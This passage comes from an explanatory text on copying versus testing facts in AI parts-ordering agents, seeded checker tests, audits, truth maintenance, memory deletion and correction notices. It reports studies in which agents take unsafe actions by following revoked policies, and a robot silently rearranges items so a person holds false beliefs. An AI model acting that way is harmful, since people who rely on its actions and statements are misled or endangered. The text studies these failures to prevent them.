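The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they copy has just tested the fact. Their success attracts more copiers, who increasingly copy one another. The information they copy gets older, and their advantage shrinks until copying and testing pay the same. At that point, 83% of agents copy and the average payoff is $60, the same as if every agent tested for itself. This result is known as Rogers' paradox, in which cheap copying spreads because it helps the individual but leaves the population no better off.

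The paradox applies at the point where the shares stop changing. Natural selection pushed the snerdwumps there, and depot managers might push their agents there too if each picks the cheapest policy for their own agent. A company that sets the rules for all its agents can stop before that point. In the example, having about half of them test would earn $71 on average.

#### Copy first, then test

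A better solution is to combine copying with individual learning. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied learners who copy first and learn individually only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. In their model, this strategy always beat pure copying and usually beat pure individual learning. Suppose every agent in the depot example used it and could recognize a bad copy at once, without losing anything. Only 5% of copies would be wrong and need a test each month, so the average cost of testing would be $2 and the average gain $98.

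Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy competes well with the alternatives except when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment changes very quickly, or when copying takes much more resources than individual learning. Agents may also be unable to tell whether a copied fact is satisfactory. A part with the wrong bolt holes fails at once, but one that wears out early looks fine for months, and a bad brake part can cause an accident before anyone notices the fault. For such parts, the agent should hold the copied fact apart and have somebody test it before the truck goes out.

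#### People learning from AI

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to Rogers' model. In its simulations, 1,000 people could learn individually or from the AI, which learned from them by taking the population's average after each step. This is a rough picture of a language model trained on what people write.

The population's understanding of its world settled at the same level with the AI as without it, even when the AI was easier to learn from than other people. Making the AI unavailable whenever people would probably learn better on their own reduced their reliance on it but didn't raise that level.

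Critical learning, in which people could look at the AI's answer and then decide to find out for themselves, improved the population's understanding, though less in a fast-changing world. An AI that learned directly from the world also helped if its learning took few resources and usually succeeded. If it often drew wrong conclusions, it made the population worse off unless people judged its answers critically.

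The researchers then assumed that relying on the AI weakens people's own ability to learn. Each time a person learned from the AI, their chance of succeeding alone fell by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by more than half. Critical learning produced less understanding than it had without this effect. When people could also learn from one another, at a higher cost, they gradually used the AI less and understanding stayed high.

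These are simple simulations with chosen numbers, and they don't show how quickly real people lose skills. But critical learning needs someone who can still test a copied answer when it looks wrong. If the truck company's mechanics always accept what the agent has learned about replacement parts, they may eventually be unable to tell it that B doesn't fit.

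## Measuring whether the checks work and undoing mistakes

Whether to check what an agent has learned or hold it apart depends heavily on the catch rate, which a company can't get from its ordinary records. The company can measure this rate by giving its checkers some claims it already knows are false.

### Slipping known errors into the queue

Someone who isn't involved in the checking writes 50 false facts, called seeds, and mixes them into the normal queue over several weeks. An easy way to write a seed is to change a detail in a confirmed fact, such as the year from which B fits. The checkers know that the company runs such tests, but not which facts are seeds. The software keeps a separate list of the seeds and blocks their use, so an accepted seed can't lead to a real order.

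If the checkers reject 42 of the 50 seeds, the estimated catch rate is 84%. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 92%. If a tenth of new facts are false and the checkers also reject 5% of the true ones, an 84% catch rate would leave 1.8% of accepted facts false. Across the confidence interval, that share would range from 0.9% to 3.2%. Catching 168 of 200 seeds would narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 78% to 88%.

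The overall rate can also hide a weakness in catching one kind of error. The company might include ten seeds for each of five kinds: a mistaken source, a misreading, a rule applied too broadly, a stale fact and a planted claim. If the checkers caught all ten of each of the first three kinds, nine stale facts and only three planted claims, they would score 42 out of 50. A company worried about dishonest dealers would care more that the checkers caught only three of the ten planted claims.

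The test should also include facts known to be true, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every false seed. The share of true seeds the checker rejects estimates its false rejection rate.

Seeds only measure how well checkers catch errors that somebody thought of. A seed writer who wrongly believes that B fits every truck will never write that claim as a false seed. If the same model writes the seeds and checks them, the test will probably miss the errors that model is most prone to.

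### Auditing facts that passed

To find accidental errors, the company audits a random sample of promoted facts. Someone examines each one much more carefully than the original checkers did, for example by measuring the part.

If an audit of 300 facts finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of facts. If the audit finds three errors in 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

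These limits assume that the auditor recognizes every false fact. If the auditor recognizes only 80% of them, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. The sample also has to be random, since the company can't learn much about the other facts by reviewing only those that somebody complained about. The company should audit brake parts separately, because even if fewer than 1% of all facts are false, one of them could be a dangerous claim about brakes. It can also audit a smaller sample of rejected facts to estimate how many true ones it is losing.

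The two methods are useful checks on each other. If the checkers catch 84% of false facts, as they did in the seeded test, an audit of 300 promoted facts should find five or six false ones. If it finds 15, real errors are either more common than the company assumed or harder to catch than the seeds. If it finds none, errors may be rarer than assumed, or the auditor may be missing the same ones as the checkers.

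Auditing a bigger sample doesn't catch errors that the auditor shares. If the peers, the mechanic and the auditor all rely on a catalog with a misprint, the audit will miss it even if it covers every fact. Fitting the part or looking at returns and breakdowns can expose the misprint, because that evidence doesn't come from the catalog, but breakdowns can take months to appear.

### Warning signs between tests

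Seeded tests and audits take work, so a company may run them only a few times a year. Between runs, it can watch its ordinary records for four signs of trouble.

- **Approval rates near 100%.** With the numbers above, checkers should approve about 87% of facts. A much higher rate could mean that the agent has become more accurate, or that an overloaded expert is approving everything.
- **Review times that shrink as the queue grows.** A mechanic may spend six minutes on a fact when ten are waiting and ninety seconds when eighty are. Practice also makes people faster, so the company should compare how many seeds he catches in busy and quiet weeks.
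- **Many facts traced to one source.** If 60 of 200 promoted facts come from one dealer's database, a single fault there could affect all 60. This may be unavoidable, but it is a good reason to audit that source more often.
- **Corrections that arrive only after use.** The software can record when the agent first used each fact and when somebody corrected it. If 15 of the 20 errors found in a quarter came to light after an order, the company is finding most of its known errors by buying the wrong parts.

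### Withdrawing conclusions along with their reasons

When an audit finds a false fact, the company also has to find everything the agent concluded from it. Jon Doyle worked on this problem in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT and a 1979 paper. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes Doyle's truth maintenance system as an independent module that manages the beliefs of a general problem-solving program.

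The module stores the reasons for each belief. A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid reason and "out" otherwise. A reason is normally valid when all the beliefs it cites are in, though it can also require some belief to be out, as in "B is safe unless there is a recall." When a belief goes out, the module uses the stored reasons to find and relabel the beliefs that depended on it. Two beliefs can't keep each other in, because each needs support that doesn't lead back to itself.

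Suppose the parts agent has the beliefs below, and the manufacturer then withdraws its catalog listing for B after reports that the part can work loose on some trucks.

| Belief | Reasons | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The manufacturer lists B for trucks built after 2019 | Catalog page | Out |
| 2. Truck 14 dates from 2021 | Company records | In |
| 3. B was still secure on truck 14 after 10,000 miles | Repair record | In |
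| 4. B fits truck 14 | 1 and 2 together, or 3 alone | In, because of 3 |
| 5. B replaces A on all the newer trucks | 1 | Out |
| 6. The depot should stock ten Bs | 5 | Out |

The agent drops the stocking plan even though the withdrawal didn't mention it. It keeps belief 4 because that belief has a second reason. If the manufacturer later restores the listing, beliefs 5 and 6 return without anyone working them out again.

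Withdrawing belief 5 leaves open whether B fits the newer trucks, so the agent should ask about B again before ordering any more. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) refers to a 1985 theory that distinguishes removing a belief from adopting its opposite. Truth maintenance can't cancel an order that the agent has already sent, so somebody has to find and reverse such actions separately.

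#### Truth maintenance in current agents

Many agent memory systems don't trace consequences in this way. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) compares several, including Mem0, A-MEM, Zep and Generative Agents, and lists none of these four as able to work out what depends on a withdrawn premise.

The gap can cause harm. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated long chats in which an agent checks items, remembers the results and later decides whether to publish the items. For example, a software library passes because it uses a model that passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Many sessions later, a notice arrives that the key has been revoked, with no mention of the library. Other chats covered research data and manufactured parts.

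An agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that were no longer sound because something earlier in the chain had failed. Every note had been true when the agent wrote it. Giving the agent a window large enough for its whole memory only reduced the share to 25%.

The Tether system adds a field to each stored result that lists the exact versions of the items the result depends on. It fills in this field when it records the result, while the dependencies are still in view. Before the agent reads its notes, Tether searches the whole store and marks a result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the unsound items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was just as safe, but required 32% more checks than Tether.

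These results depend on recording the links. When dependencies came up in a different session from the results, Tether's failure rate rose to between 9% and 22%. If an agent learns in March that B fits, and in May which catalog edition that conclusion was based on, it could easily miss the connection.

Recording too many links also causes trouble. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgments about dependency can lead to unnecessary revisions as well as missed ones. In *TRACE*, the system that gives statements a period of validity, one step proposes memories that a new observation might affect, and another checks whether the old statement could still be current. A new observation doesn't invalidate a memory just because they share a topic. For example, a change of destination may invalidate a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't.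 A change in B's price is also no reason to doubt that B fits.

#### Keeping the old record without using it

A withdrawn fact can still be useful as history, for example to explain why the company bought thirty Bs in March. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, therefore give each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. If a hotel sells out, the note that it has rooms becomes superseded, the claim based on that note needs verification, and the decision to book becomes historical only. The original text of all three stays in the store.

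Removing this chain of updates raised the number of wrong final answers from 3 to 11 in a 300-question test, a difference too small to rule out chance. The researchers also supplied the links between memories, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could have found them.

Marking a record as withdrawn helps only if the software acts on the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems with pairs of policies, one revoked and one current. For example, the revoked policy might allow a single reviewer to approve a software release, while the current one forbids this. Two systems returned both policies, though one did so only with a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

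The agents received only the text of the policies, without the label showing that one had been revoked. Software between the memory and the agent should therefore remove withdrawn records before the agent reads them, unless someone has asked about the past.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a false fact may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it elsewhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons, shared stores and audit records as places where traces can remain. For part B, traces could also remain in an ordering script, a stocking plan and a note at another depot.

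Several experiments cited in the survey measured how much information survives deletion. They mostly used private information that a user wants removed, but a false fact can persist in the same ways.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented code, let the software build a summary, and then deleted the original message. One direct question recovered the code in 68% of cases in one set of tests and 64% in another. Matched agents that had never seen the code never produced it. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message reduced recovery to zero, but the researchers had complete provenance records, which companies often lack.

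An agent may be able to work out a deleted fact again even when no copy remains. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied each secret. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret, models given the remaining evidence still recovered 85% to 99% of them. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model from a list of search results, left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable. Ten well-chosen deletions would have been enough for every secret, but the searches often missed the important messages.

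The parts agent could relearn its mistake if the company deletes "B replaces A" but keeps invoices for twelve Bs and a list of the trucks that received them, all of which used to take A. An agent reading these records could reasonably conclude that B replaces A. The company needs the invoices for its accounts, so it should also keep a note that it tested the claim and found it false.

#### Plans and unfinished work

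Removing information from a running agent requires clearing more than its stored notes. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a record was deleted from memory during a session, the information came out exactly as often as before, in 86% to 100% of cases depending on the task. It remained in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Telling the agent to forget the information made it come up less often in ordinary tasks, but at least one of six probing questions always revealed it.

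The influence can remain even when the agent never mentions the fact. In another test, the agent chose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. With the original message removed but the summary kept, it still avoided that provider 80% of the time, compared with 32% for an agent that had never seen the objection. None of the agents repeated the reason, so a search for the deleted words would have found nothing.

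The researchers return the agent to a saved point just before the false claim arrived, remove the claim, and have the agent repeat the later steps. If a session has 100 steps and the false claim entered at step 80, the agent repeats 21 of them. In the tests, this method worked as well as a complete restart and recomputed about a ninth as much text. It can't undo actions outside the session, so an agent that ordered B at step 90 still has to cancel the order.

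#### The price of thorough deletion

Removing everything that might depend on a fact can destroy a lot of useful memory. The survey describes LinEra, a system that treats everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. When the model summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a standard score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model worked through four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A company that expects to make corrections should have its agents write small notes that each draw on few sources.

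#### Testing a deletion

The company can test deletion much as it tests a checker. It stores a harmless invented fact, lets the agent summarize and use it, deletes it, and asks the agent about it in several ways. Asking the same questions before the deletion shows whether they work, and asking an agent that never saw the fact shows how often a guess would succeed.

An agent's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that the fact is gone from its memory. In one memory system that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent could answer about 57% to 60% of questions through its normal search after the first deletion, but 96% to 99% when the researchers gave it the surviving evidence directly. A different search might have found that evidence.

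Scoring errors can also hide failures. Saleh and colleagues found that two models scored zero for recovery only because the scoring program looked for the code in the wrong part of the reply. In one set of tests, about three quarters of the replies contained the code. Someone should read a sample of the replies before the company trusts a perfect score.

### Correcting other agents and people

Fixing the agent's own memory doesn't change what it has already told others. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, AAMAS 2023) uses its title term for changes in others' knowledge or beliefs that are not part of an AI system's stated goal. A system can cause a false belief by saying something untrue, by acting in a way that others misread, or by changing the world without telling anyone, so that a true belief goes out of date. It can also leave people ignorant, for example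 by moving an object so that they no longer know where it is.

In a simulated kitchen, a robot cooks with utensils and dishes from two cupboards, and a person then comes to fetch one of them. The robot finishes fastest by putting everything back in one cupboard. When the person needed the dishes, they lost seven points by looking in the original cupboard first. In a variation where the person would check only one cupboard, they never finished.

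The researchers then also rewarded the robot for how well the person was likely to do afterwards, given what the person had seen. The robot now put each item back where it had found it, which lost it four points. The method is limited because the researchers wrote the person's possible behavior by hand, and because the robot avoids causing a false belief only if the belief would lower the person's score. Still, the experiment shows why a silent correction can be harmful. If the parts agent stops treating B as a replacement without telling the mechanic, the mechanic may keep fitting the Bs already on the shelf.

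To send corrections, the software needs a log of everyone who received the claim, including other agents. A correction for part B might look like this:

- Withdrawn claim: B can replace A on our trucks built after 2019. The parts agent sent you this on March 3.
- New status: false for trucks built from 2023 on. The claim still holds for trucks built from 2020 to 2022.
- Reason: the manufacturer reports that B can work loose on the later trucks. Its notice is attached.
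- Known effects: the plan to stock ten Bs, the ordering script at three depots, and trucks 31 and 37, which have B fitted.
- What to do: stop ordering B for the later trucks, and inspect trucks 31 and 37 before they go out again.
- Replacement: none confirmed. Ask the mechanic.
- Reply by Friday: confirm what you changed, and list anyone to whom you passed the claim.

The exact wording of the old claim lets an agent find its copies. The status has to distinguish a false claim from one that has lost its support, because people may need to remove a part if the claim is false but only check it if the support is gone. The list of effects addresses the problem in Wang, Wu and colleagues' simulation, where notices named only the original failure. The list will usually be incomplete, so each recipient also has to trace what it concluded from the claim.

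Including what still holds also helps prevent people from acting on information that is true but incomplete. In another kitchen experiment, the robot left a cupboard open, and the person saw food inside but not that it had expired. The person was right that there was food, but eating it made them sick. Similarly, a mechanic who hears only that "B has a problem on trucks from 2023" might assume that B is safe on a truck from 2016, even though the bolt holes don't match.

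The request for replies matters because the claim may have spread further than the log records. If nine of twelve recipients confirm, the company should contact the other three and block orders for B at their depots until they confirm.

### Setting dates for checking again

Some corrections are predictable, because prices change and manufacturers revise their catalogs. A company can use its own records to estimate how quickly a kind of fact goes out of date. Suppose it checks 200 facts about replacement parts after six months and finds that 23 have changed, or about 2% a month. To keep no more than 5% of these facts out of date, it has to check them again after about two and a half months.

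A better date also takes account of the price of a check and the harm a stale fact does. If checks are *T* months apart, a fact that changes will on average stay wrong for half that time. The average cost per month is then about

c/T + sHT/2

where *c* is the price of a check, *s* the share of facts that go out of date each month and *H* the loss for each month that the agent relies on a stale fact. This cost is lowest when

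T = √(2c / (sH))

If a check costs $60, 2% of facts change each month and a stale fact costs $300 a month, the best interval between checks is about four and a half months. If a stale fact about brakes would cost $30,000 a month, the interval shrinks to about two weeks. A loss a hundred times larger means checking ten times as often. The formula works only if few facts change between checks, so it suits fittings better than daily prices.

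Some events, such as a new catalog, a recall or a failed part, should trigger a check before the date arrives. Tether treats a newer version of anything in the chain as a reason to check again. This is cautious, because the new version may not affect the old result. The agent may also have to repeat the check every time it reads the note. A company can avoid this repetition by recording which new version somebody has already examined.

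A conclusion should expire no later than the first of the facts it depends on. If the price of B is valid for one day and its fit for three months, a purchase plan that depends on both is valid for one day. The new check must use the catalog or the part itself, because rereading the agent's own note will only confirm what the agent wrote.

Finally, the company should spread out the expiry dates. If it promotes 1,000 facts in one week and gives them all the same lifetime, they will all expire within a week of each other. A mechanic who can check twelve a day would need about 83 working days to check them all, and the last facts would be months overdue. It is better to give the riskiest facts the earliest dates and spread the others over the following months.
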